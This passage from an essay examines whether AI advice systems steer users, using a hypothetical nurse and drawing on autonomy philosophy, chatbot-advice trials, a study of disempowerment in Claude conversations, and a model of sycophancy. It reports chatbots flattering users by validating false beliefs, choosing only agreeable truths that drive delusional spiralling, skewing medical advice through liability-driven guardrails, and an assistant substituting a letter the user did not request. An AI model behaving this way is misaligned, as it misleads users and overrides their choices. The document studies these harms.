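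Gerald Dworkin saw that someone else might have manufactured the endorsement, so in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976) he added a requirement of procedural independence. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) explains this as a concern with how people come to identify a desire as their own. Deception or manipulation would undermine that process.

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) argued that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that blocks self-reflection, such as drugs or hypnosis, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he described failing this test as alienation, in which the person sees how she came to want something and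 repudiates it.

The two tests can give different results. A nurse who loves her new life passes Frankfurt's test whatever happened during the eight months, but she fails Christman's if an honest look at those months would make her disown the plans that resulted.

### Agency, autonomy and "autocomplete for life"

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, distinguishes agency from autonomy, which the phrase "her own choice" can conflate. Agency is the power to act effectively, including choosing good means to one's ends. Autonomy is self-rule, or ownership of one's judgements about what is true and what to do. The oracle increased the nurse's agency, since she managed a move she might not have managed otherwise. Her autonomy depends on where the priorities behind the move came from.

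Koralus thinks AI puts both at risk. People who refuse its help may find modern life too complicated to act in, while those who accept it may find that their priorities come less and less from themselves. He calls the second danger "autocomplete for life", a phrase he credits to Brendan McCord. The comparison is apt because each word a phone keyboard suggests is sensible and easy to ignore, but a message made by accepting them all may not be what the writer meant to say.

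Koralus also suggests how this could happen without any bad advice. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so a system that takes part in most of their decisions can come to shape the criteria they use. An oracle answers some kinds of question much better than others. It can give the nurse exact figures for pay and rent, but it can tell her little about how much she would miss the people on her ward. After 200 questions, she may be weighing her life mostly by the things the oracle answers well. Koralus argues for this but has no measurements of it.

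Koralus's own test, unlike Christman's, is forward-looking. A judgement is yours if it would hold up under an appropriate range of further questions, no matter who raises them. For example, someone who is sure that a glance at his watch tells him the time may change his mind about what counts as knowledge when a philosopher asks about a stopped watch that happens to be right. The new view is fully his even though someone else raised the question. But Koralus thinks that a system can reliably help people reach such judgements only if it is itself seeking the truth and aiming at judgements that hold up, which in his view makes it an agent of a kind. His view counts against the hope that an oracle without aims will be the safest one for autonomy.

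### The nurse reads her transcript

Suppose the nurse reads all 200 questions and answers in her new flat. She would find nothing to resist in most of them. For example, she wanted to know what physiotherapists earn, and the oracle told her.

Then she reaches an evening in the third month when she had asked whether it was normal to cry after a shift, and the oracle had described the symptoms of burnout. Until then she had thought she was having a bad winter. In every later question she describes a condition caused by the ward. She may feel that the answer helped her see what was wrong, or that a textbook description replaced her own account of her life. Under Christman's test, her reaction decides the matter, provided she is thinking clearly.

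The nurse may also notice that she never asked outright whether to leave. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson cite research showing that pregnant women often make "microdecisions" about tests and put off the important decision until the last possible moment, because the whole situation is too hard to face at once. If the nurse recognises herself in that, her small questions were how she decided. If she finds that she never decided at any point, she has more reason to disown the result.

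The transcript doesn't include the true answers that the oracle could have given her but didn't. If the oracle's selection of answers favoured leaving, somebody has to tell her so before she can judge how her plans came about. She might not mind a bias that came from the oracle's sources, but she would probably be furious to learn that a company had arranged it to recruit staff, even though the transcript would be identical in both cases.

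Her reading also comes late, when she already has a new job and a lease, and people tend to make peace with what they have already done.

A harder difficulty is that two nurses could read the same transcript, with the same facts behind it, and react differently. Christman would have to conclude that the answers left one with plans of her own and the other without. That result is acceptable in a theory of ownership, which concerns a person's relation to her own past, but awkward in a theory of steering, because the oracle did the same thing to both nurses. The test is therefore better for judging whether a nurse's new life is her own than whether the oracle steered her towards it.

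### Objections and replies

If the nurse had stayed on the ward because she wrongly believed that retraining cost three times what it does, staying would have been less her own choice than leaving was. True information usually makes a choice more a person's own, so an autonomy view that treated it as a threat would be mistaken. Some people who test negative for Huntington's disease regret decisions they made about marriage, work or children before they knew. Even bad news can help. Sandi Wiggins and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, found that a year after testing, people who had learned that their risk was higher were less depressed than those whose risk remained unclear.

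Accurate information usually helps people govern themselves, but not always. The large majority who decline the Huntington's test are not failing to govern themselves, since many have decided that they would rather keep hope than have certainty. A true fact can also displace a person's own reasons. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would stand by that choice on reflection. But a large sign showing the day's most popular dishes makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders one of those instead, even though the sign may be accurate. Information helps most when it bears on something the person already cares about, and is riskier when it introduces a new standard that they have no time to examine.

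A second objection is that the nurse may no longer be a reliable judge of the answers. If they changed what she values, they also changed the values by which she now approves of them, so her approval proves little. Frankfurt accepted this consequence and held that how a person came to identify with a desire makes no difference. Christman can reply that parents, schools and other influences shape everyone's standards, so no theory can require a judge whom nothing has shaped. He requires that the influence has left her ability to reflect intact. That is a fair reply, but someone must still find out whether her ability is intact, and the nurse cannot settle this by reflecting harder. She could look for external signs, such as whether she can still state the case for staying in terms that a former colleague would recognise.

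George Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone good reasons and true evidence can be disrespectful when the persuader acts from distrust of her ability to find or weigh the reasons herself, and when he offers them before she has had the chance to do so. A man who is making up his mind about a marriage proposal may rightly resent a friend who arrives with divorce statistics, even if the statistics are sound.

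Most of the insult is gone because the nurse asked for her answers, and an oracle that has no opinions of her cannot distrust her. The objection about timing is stronger, since prompt, complete answers can take away chances for her to work something out herself, even if she asked for them. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, answer a similar worry about AI advisers with the case of Theodore, who lets a trusted adviser manage his retirement savings because he would rather spend his time on other things. Nobody should criticise him for that. But they concede that someone who always deferred to a machine on weighty moral choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself. Questions about rents are like Theodore's savings, but the question of whether to end a marriage is much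 closer to the moral case.

Tsai's objection applies more strongly to the counsellors than to the oracle. When they ask an adult who has requested a test whether she has really thought about the result, they are openly doubting her deliberation. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson accept this, and say they would not test anyone who refused all counselling.

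## A trial of chatbot life advice: the outcome view

On the outcome view, the oracle steers the nurse to the extent that she ends up somewhere different from where she would have ended up without it. Her feelings about the answers don't matter, so two nurses who react differently to the same transcript are a problem for the autonomy view but not for the outcome view.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but researchers can estimate the gap for a group by randomly assigning people to different kinds of conversation and comparing what happens to them.

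### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it, such as whether they were overdue for promotion. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time. A randomly chosen comparison group, a ninth of the participants, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

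About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Among those who had discussed a problem, the figure was 77.7% when the model had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it did not. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes.

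They were no better off for it. On a combined score from 90 questionnaire items, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had almost disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

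For the outcome view, the 75.6% is of limited use, because a man who had already decided to see his doctor before the chatbot suggested it could truthfully say he had followed the advice. Subtracting the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't solve this, because the two groups received advice about different things. It would be better to ask both groups whether they had, say, applied for a new job, and compare the answers. The trial did compare the groups this way on well-being, and the gap was close to zero. Some people's gains could have offset other people's losses in that average, but the share whose depression or anxiety clearly worsened was also similar in every group, at roughly 6% to 8%.

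The trial can't show what months of use would do. Each participant had one conversation, a filter replaced any harmful replies, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they did. The chatbot also had instructions to help with a problem, whereas the nurse's oracle only answers questions. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial can't compare using a chatbot with not using one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds little research that makes this comparison.

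Repetition seems to matter. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated exposure, and much less with whether the model knew anything about them. Longer studies provide weaker evidence. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being about a year later, but only 37% of them answered the second survey. Neither study randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, so unhappiness may have led people to the chatbots.

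### Measuring the gap

The figures here are invented, because no trial has followed people like the nurse for eight months. They describe 100 hypothetical copies of her, all starting in January in the same circumstances. The table gives the share who end up in each place.

| | Stays in her job | Moves to another nursing job | Retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the oracle | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| With the oracle | 25% | 25% | 50% |
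| Difference | 45 points | 5 points | 40 points |

The differences add up to 90 points, and half of that is 45 points, or 0.45. Halving corrects for counting each nurse who changes destination twice, once as a loss to the place she would have been and once as a gain to the place she is. If *p* is the share in each place without the oracle and *q* the share with it, the measure is ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It runs from 0, when the oracle makes no difference to the shares, to 1, when no destination possible without the oracle is possible with it.

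A score of 0.45 means that at least 45 of the 100 nurses ended up somewhere they otherwise would not have. The true number could be higher, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. If the oracle's answers led one nurse to give up on retraining and another to take it up, the shares would stay the same. With these figures, all 100 could in principle have ended up somewhere different.

The score also measures how well you could guess whether one of these nurses had an oracle from where she ended up. If she was equally likely to have had one or not, the best strategy is to guess that she did unless she stayed in her job. You would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

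Computer scientists have defined a similar measure for companies. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) take each change a firm could make to its algorithm and ask how far, on average, the change would move users from what they would otherwise have done. The firm's power is the largest of these averages. An investigator doesn't need to know what the firm wants or whether the firm is getting it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes this power as the ability "to steer a population", so at least some researchers already use "steer" without requiring an aim.

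A hospital experiment illustrates the measure with real data. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China, where they offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The offer lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. For them, the estimated drop in prescriptions was 27 points and the estimated rise in tests was 16 points.

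With only two possible outcomes, the measure is the difference between the shares, so the chatbot's influence on its users' prescriptions was 0.27. The effect on prescriptions faded in the following months, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have tests.

### A diagnosis and a timetable

Suppose a man with stomach pain has a 90% chance of staying at home and a 10% chance of going to hospital. After a doctor correctly tells him that he has appendicitis, his chance of staying at home falls to 2%. The doctor's influence is 0.88, nearly twice the oracle's, yet few people would say she steered him.

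The reply that a railway timetable steers very little is right for some outcomes and wrong for others. A passenger without a timetable would probably reach the same town an hour later, so the timetable has almost no influence on where she spends the weekend. But it may almost completely determine which train she catches. It is harder to argue that the diagnosis has little influence, because it may determine whether the man lives.

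Defenders of the outcome view could instead accept that the doctor steered him and add that steering is often good. That is consistent, but it makes the word "steering" much less useful, because it no longer distinguishes what worries people about the oracle from what a good doctor does.

### Compared with what?

The baseline for the 0.45 is a nurse who has no oracle and asks nobody. She might instead have searched the web or talked to a friend, and each alternative gives a different baseline. The shares below are again invented, and the last column compares each set with the oracle's 25%, 25% and 50%.

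| What she would have used instead | Stays | Moves | Retrains | Oracle's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.45 |
| A search engine | 35% | 25% | 40% | 0.10 |
| A friend who loves the ward | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.55 |
| A friend who retrained and is glad of it | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0.25 |
| A rival oracle that gives the same answers | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Compared with the friend who retrained, the oracle made the nurse more likely to stay, so the baseline can change the direction of the influence as well as its size. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin makes this point about chatbot research in general. In one set of experiments he describes, people who used ChatGPT to look into crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the web. If the nurse's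 questions were similar, the search engine's row may be closest to the truth.

The last row is the most awkward. Hardt and colleagues prove that in a simple market model, two firms with interchangeable services can leave each other with no power. Likewise, removing one of two identical oracles would change nothing for the nurse, because she would ask the other. So each oracle scores zero, even though she would probably have stayed on the ward if neither had existed.

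Tappin argues that to learn how chatbots affect people, we should compare using them with what those people would otherwise have done. This baseline is right for many purposes, but it changes as more people use chatbots. He notes that the friend you would have called may be busy using a chatbot herself. She may also have got her opinions from the same chatbot you use. The difference between asking her and asking the chatbot would then shrink, even as the chatbot's influence on both of you grew.

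The problem also arises in the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to bring about harmful decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". An honest oracle might fall outside the ban anyway, because the ban requires such a technique and significant harm as well as a changed decision.

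### Whose aim the answers served

The measure gives the same score regardless of who benefits from the change. At the Chinese hospital, the chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and about 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to guardrails that AI developers add to limit their legal liability. A developer might be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

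The 0.27 would be the same if the developers had been thinking only of the patients. Likewise, the nurse's 0.45 could come from a company recruiting staff or from an oracle with no aim, and we can't tell from the number whether the oracle would have answered differently if its answers had led her somewhere else.

### A twin who prizes security

One way to refine the outcome view is to ask where the direction of the change came from. Suppose the nurse has a twin with the same job, pay and marriage, who uses the same oracle. The nurse most wants interesting work, and her twin most wants security. If accurate answers lead the nurse to retrain and her twin to stay, the direction came from the women. A timetable passes this test because it helps one passenger go north and another go south. If both twins end up retraining, their priorities made no difference, which suggests that the direction came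 from the system.

Both twins may also have retrained because of the facts. If the hospital is about to close, both will leave regardless of their values, just as almost everyone diagnosed with appendicitis goes to hospital. To test this, one would have to rerun the twins' eight months with a second oracle that is just as accurate but selects different true answers. If both still retrain, the facts are probably responsible. If the cautious twin now stays, the first oracle's selection of answers led that twin to retrain.

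Comparing only where the twins end up can still be misleading. Suppose that without the oracle the cautious twin has a 90% chance of staying, an 8% chance of moving and a 2% chance of retraining, and that with it she has a 55% chance of staying, a 15% chance of moving and a 30% chance of retraining. She will still most likely stay and the nurse will most likely retrain, so the oracle doesn't seem to be steering them. But it raised the nurse's chance of retraining by 40 points and her twin's by 28, even though retraining is the riskiest option for someone who wants security. We should therefore compare how much the oracle changed each twin's chances, and in which direction.

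*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a common shift of this kind in an experiment with 200 American adults. Participants wrote advice for people with real dilemmas, such as a man choosing between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Before writing, 150 participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

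Compared with the readers, participants who had a conversation came to give more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale and went the same way with all three models. Yet Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike, so checking only whether people ended up more similar would have missed the shift. With only 50 people per group, the researchers could also have missed a small convergence. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI, and nobody knows whether 200 conversations would make it last.

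If chatbots push their users in a common direction, the cautious twin has some reason to worry about which direction that is. For *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums and made them choose between two options for each. All three favoured exploration and growth more than security and stability. In the careers forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, which is where the twins differ. The models are now more than a year old and were forced to choose, so the results don't show that the same preference affects which facts a model mentions when someone asks about pensions.

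The twin test would also fail to catch an oracle that told each twin only the truths she already liked, because that oracle would send the twins in different directions.

### Whether this is still an outcome view

The refined test is still based only on where people end up. It doesn't require access to the oracle's workings or a report from either twin on how she feels about her transcript. But the size of the change no longer determines the result, because the nurse's score is 0.45 whatever her twin does. The test also depends on what each woman values, which is the autonomy view's main concern. It is best understood as an outcome view based on the pattern across different people instead of one person's result.

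A strict defender of the original view can reject the refinement and say that the oracle steered both twins, even if in opposite directions. This keeps the view simple, but it also implies that a timetable steers two passengers if it leads one to go north and the other south.

If the nurse loves her new profession, the 0.45 stays the same, because the calculation, unlike a measure of loss, doesn't include how good each destination is for her. A harbour pilot who brings a ship in safely has still steered it, even though nobody has cause to complain. The experiments also showed influence without showing benefit. Most people in the UK trial said they had followed the advice, but they were no better off than the hobby group. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the hospital's patients gained, because patients may have needed some of the missing prescriptions.

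The nurse's approval may also reflect values that the answers changed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a 28-day randomised trial with daily ChatGPT conversations, support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

Suppose both twins retrain because the oracle's selection favoured it. A year later, the nurse is delighted, but her twin worries about the pension she gave up. The oracle pushed both women the same way, so it steered both, even though only one regrets the outcome.

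## Claude conversations in which users hand over decisions

Neither twin asked the oracle what she should do, but many people ask chatbots that question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or work. Anthropic excluded requests for objective information, so the nurse's questions about pay and rents would not have counted.

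On the consent view, giving someone a decision she asked for is not steering, because she got what she wanted, but the autonomy view holds that her request may itself be the first sign of a problem.

### What the researchers measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the transcripts. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion:

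- reality distortion, where the user may come to believe something false;
- value judgment distortion, where the user lets the chatbot judge what is right or what matters;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job. Claude might give him a false idea of what other work would suit him. It might lead him to put pay above the creative work he cares about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out his real motives, and he sends the letter unchanged. If every answer is accurate, only the last two can happen.

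Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But when moderate cases were included, action distortion was the most common of the three, at about 13,000 conversations. In a typical moderate case, a user asked what to do at least three times and got a specific recommendation each time. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

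The rates also rose with the user's distress, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. These links are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model rated both the user's situation and the distortion from the same transcript. Its ratings were decent but not precise. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, its ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

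### Potential, approval and regret

The rates measure "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his illness, so the potential exists even if she treats him exactly as he would wish. To tell whether a user had lost anything, one would have to know the user's values, which transcripts rarely reveal.

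The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one to the next or see what happened afterwards. They would have seen the nurse's eight months as dozens of unconnected conversations about rents and night shifts, and would probably have rated most of them "none".

Some users later told Claude what they had done. In about 270 conversations (0.018%), the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

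The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had taken actions they regretted, partly because the model counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still tended to rate their conversations favorably.

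High ratings are therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong, but they aren't evidence of harm either. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

### Coming back for the next instruction

The researchers' software also grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group. In one group rated severe, users asked Claude to direct much of their lives. In conversations that ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, they asked "what should I do" and "tell me what to say" about medical treatment, money, parenting, legal trouble and relationships. Claude answered with detailed plans, scripts and timelines, and sometimes with tarot readings. The users often reported back and asked for the next instruction. This description is approximate because the researchers noticed that such summaries did not always match the transcripts.

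Users who report back give Claude the feedback that control requires. The nurse's questions only hinted at how far she had got, whereas these users told Claude what they had done and how it had gone. That still doesn't show that Claude had an aim for them, because the aim of each plan may have been the user's own. Anthropic interprets these conversations as users voluntarily giving up their agency and Claude going along with it, not pushing them in any direction.

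### Facts, comparisons and decisions

Requests differ in how much they leave to the person who makes them.

| Request | Example | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | What does retraining cost? | Find the options, weigh them and choose |
| A comparison | How does physiotherapy compare with nursing? | Decide what matters most and choose |
| A decision or a script | Should I resign? Write the letter for me. | Accept it or reject it |

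In almost all of her 200 questions, the nurse asked for facts. In a few, she asked for comparisons, such as which of two cities would be cheaper on her pay. She never asked for a decision or a script, so she did far more of the work herself than the users who came back for instructions.

Researchers have not yet found the point at which consultation "hardens into deference or substitution" (*The Social Consequences of AI Delegation*, 2026). The wording of the request is not a reliable guide, because an answer can go further than the question did. This is easiest to miss in comparisons. Sharma and colleagues' rating instructions treat help with a table for choosing between three flats as harmless, because the user fills in the values and makes the choice. But if the oracle compares physiotherapy with nursing by pay, hours and length of training, it leaves out how much the person asking likes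 her colleagues.

The same instructions contain a more useful test, under which answering becomes directing when the answer introduces a ranking of priorities that the person has neither given nor accepted. "Take the job because you said you value stability" applies a value the user has stated. "Take the job because it pays more" puts money first, which the user may never have done. An oracle would pass if it told the cautious twin to stay because she had put security first, but even a perfectly accurate table could fail if it introduced such a ranking.

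The test shows whose values an answer serves, but not who made the decision. Sharma and colleagues would still count a string of such recommendations as action distortion, even if each rested on the user's stated values. The test also depends on people knowing their ranking before they ask. If Koralus is right that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, the nurse may not yet have a ranking for the oracle to apply.

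Scripts raise a separate problem, because people may use them without noticing what is in them. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 Americans pull out of an imaginary investment and tell an AI assistant to write the cancellation letter. Yang had written the assistant's replies in advance. Sixty participants received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and 45 of them sent it. Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 felt no more pressure to change their minds than people who had received the letter they asked for.

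Some of the other 34 may have noticed the switch and preferred it, since 26 of the 60 people who got the right letter also ended up favouring suspension. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, only send it, hold it or ask for changes. But the result is a problem for anyone who thinks pressing "send" proves consent. These participants had asked for a cancellation, so even on that view the substitute letter has to count as steering.

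### The case for handing over a decision

Most of the users in the Claude study got what they requested, and a defender of the consent view can ask what Claude should have done instead. The rating instructions favour replies that turn the question back to the user, for example by asking what matters most to her. This often helps, but a woman who has thought about her marriage for a year and wants an opinion may find it as evasive as parents find a geneticist who will not say what he would do. If Claude withholds a recommendation for her own good, it puts its idea of a proper decision ahead of hers.

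People can also run their own lives by delegating, as Theodore does when he lets an adviser manage his savings. Nobody can think hard about everything, and a person who had to work out her own mortgage, diet and tax return would have less time for the choices she cares about. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deference is not inherently a problem and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority.

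Erler and Müller consider a bolder defence based on the extended mind thesis, the view that an outside tool can become part of someone's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark's conditions are that the tool is reliably available, that its information is easy to access, and that the person accepts that information more or less automatically. If an AI adviser met these conditions, its reasoning would count as the user's own. Erler and Müller point out that the thesis is controversial. It also has the strange consequence that the less a user checked the advice, the stronger her claim to have reasoned it out herself.

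Most people seem to want something more limited. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States and found that they distinguished between how much of a task an AI should do and who should have authority over it. In their written answers, many were happy for it to do much of the work if they could approve the result or make the final decision. They would probably accept a draft resignation letter more readily than an instruction to resign.

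### When the request shows the loss

Theodore's arrangement works because he has a purpose for his money and can dismiss an adviser who fails to serve it. Some of the most dependent Claude users no longer seemed to be in that position. They asked questions like "should I shower or eat first" and wanted instructions before almost everything they did. Such a person consents to each instruction using the same judgement she says she can no longer rely on. This case best supports the autonomy view, because the request that is supposed to justify the answer is also evidence that she has lost autonomy.

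A user's happiness with the arrangement does not settle the question. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who gladly lets her husband's preferences decide her clothes, her guests and the city she lives in. Her deference may be part of her deepest self, and she may have acquired it as other people acquire their values, so she could pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's. Garnett concludes that her choice to defer can be fully autonomous even though the life she has chosen contains less autonomy. If so, both sides are partly right, because a user can freely decide to let Claude run her week and still have less autonomy during it.

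Garnett distinguishes the wife, who does things because her husband wants them, from someone who defers to an expert, so the argument doesn't cover everyone who takes advice. Someone who follows Claude's advice about a mortgage because she thinks it is probably correct is deferring to an expert. The users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission were much closer to the wife. An oracle with no wishes has no will for users to obey, although the company that owns it may have wishes.

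Andrea Westlund's test for autonomy is easier to apply. She thinks an autonomous person holds herself answerable to criticism from outside, as Jackson (2018) explains in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*. Suppose a friend asks a Claude user why she left her husband. If she can defend the decision and takes the friend's doubts seriously, it doesn't matter much that she first heard some of her reasons from Claude. If she can only reply that Claude told her to, and sees no need to say more, she has handed over both the decision and the responsibility for defending it.

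People who delegate decisions and people who watch them do it often disagree about whether it helps. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent users felt that chatbots helped them make the right decisions. Bystanders saw taking big decisions to a chatbot as a sign of struggle, and some thought it held back the user's development. Neither group could see what the users would have done without a chatbot. Someone who now asks Claude about everything might otherwise have asked her mother, or been unable to decide at all.

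The number of decisions probably matters more than how serious each one is. A patient who tells her surgeon to choose between two operations has handed over one serious decision but still makes the rest herself. A user who asks Claude what to do about lunch, work, her boyfriend and her bedtime has kept few decisions for herself, even if each answer is sensible.

### What accuracy would change

Many of Claude's answers in these conversations were inaccurate. It told some users that a glance or an emoji proved someone loved them, and confirmed other users' fears of organised persecution. Such validation was the most common source of reality distortion, followed by giving exact figures for things nobody could know. An honest oracle would do little of this, so the 1 in 1,300 rate for beliefs is a poor guide to how the oracle would affect the nurse.

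Honesty would also change how the oracle answered a request for a decision. Suppose the nurse had asked whether to resign, and the oracle believed that she would earn more and sleep better but lose most of her friends. Unless she had told it how much each of these mattered to her, it could not honestly give a confident yes. It would have to say that the answer depended on her priorities and leave that part of the decision to her.

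Scripts would be much less affected. A resignation letter in the nurse's name doesn't express the oracle's beliefs, so an honest oracle could write her a persuasive one without having a view on whether she should send it.

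## Chatbots that tell only truths the user likes

An honest oracle cannot lie to the nurse, but it still has to choose what to tell her. Suppose she asks how retraining turns out for nurses her age. It could truthfully answer that most of them earn back the cost within four years, or that one in five drops out of the course. Even if it gives both facts, it could add many others, so it needs some rule for what to say first and where to stop.

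The slanted oracle that favoured leaving six times in ten would push every user the same way, but the direction of a rule can also depend on the user. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with whatever its user already thinks. It can do this without saying anything false, by choosing truths that support the user's view.

### Two headlines and one reply

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who reasons flawlessly from what she hears. They built a mathematical model of a user who is unsure which of two views is true,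 for example whether vaccines are safe (*H* = 1) or dangerous (*H* = 0). Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot finds two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. One might be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction.
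3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random, while a pleasing bot picks the one that most supports the view she has just stated.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her odds by how much likelier the reported fact would be if one view were true than if the other were.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring that view. If vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 2/5. A fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely under the view it favours, so each report multiplies or divides the user's odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5. This moves her log-odds up or down by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

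Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot reports a fact favouring that view with probability 0.40. A pleasing bot does so unless both facts favour safety, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its probability is 0.64. With the impartial bot, her average movement towards the false view is (0.40 − 0.60) × 0.41, or about −0.08, so she moves towards the truth. With the pleasing bot, it is (0.64 − 0.36) × 0.41, or about +0.11, so the average reply misleads her, even though the facts are the same and every report is true.

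If she says that vaccines are safe, the pleasing bot helps her.

| What the user says | How the bot picks | Chance of a fact favouring the false view | Average movement towards the false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | At random | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Dangerous | To please her | 0.64 | +0.11 |
| Safe | At random | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Safe | To please her | 0.16 | −0.28 |

A user who is exactly undecided will state each view half the time, so the average effect of the pleasing bot's first reply is the mean of +0.11 and −0.28, or about −0.08, the same as for the impartial bot. The bots' effects differ later because each reply changes what she is likely to say next. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the false view, the pleasing bot on average makes her more confident in it. Three more misleading facts than accurate ones are enough to take an undecided user past that point.

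### After 100 rounds

Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations, each starting with an undecided user. They varied how often the bot tried to please her, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted how many users became at least 99% confident in the false view at any point. Reaching that confidence takes 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones.

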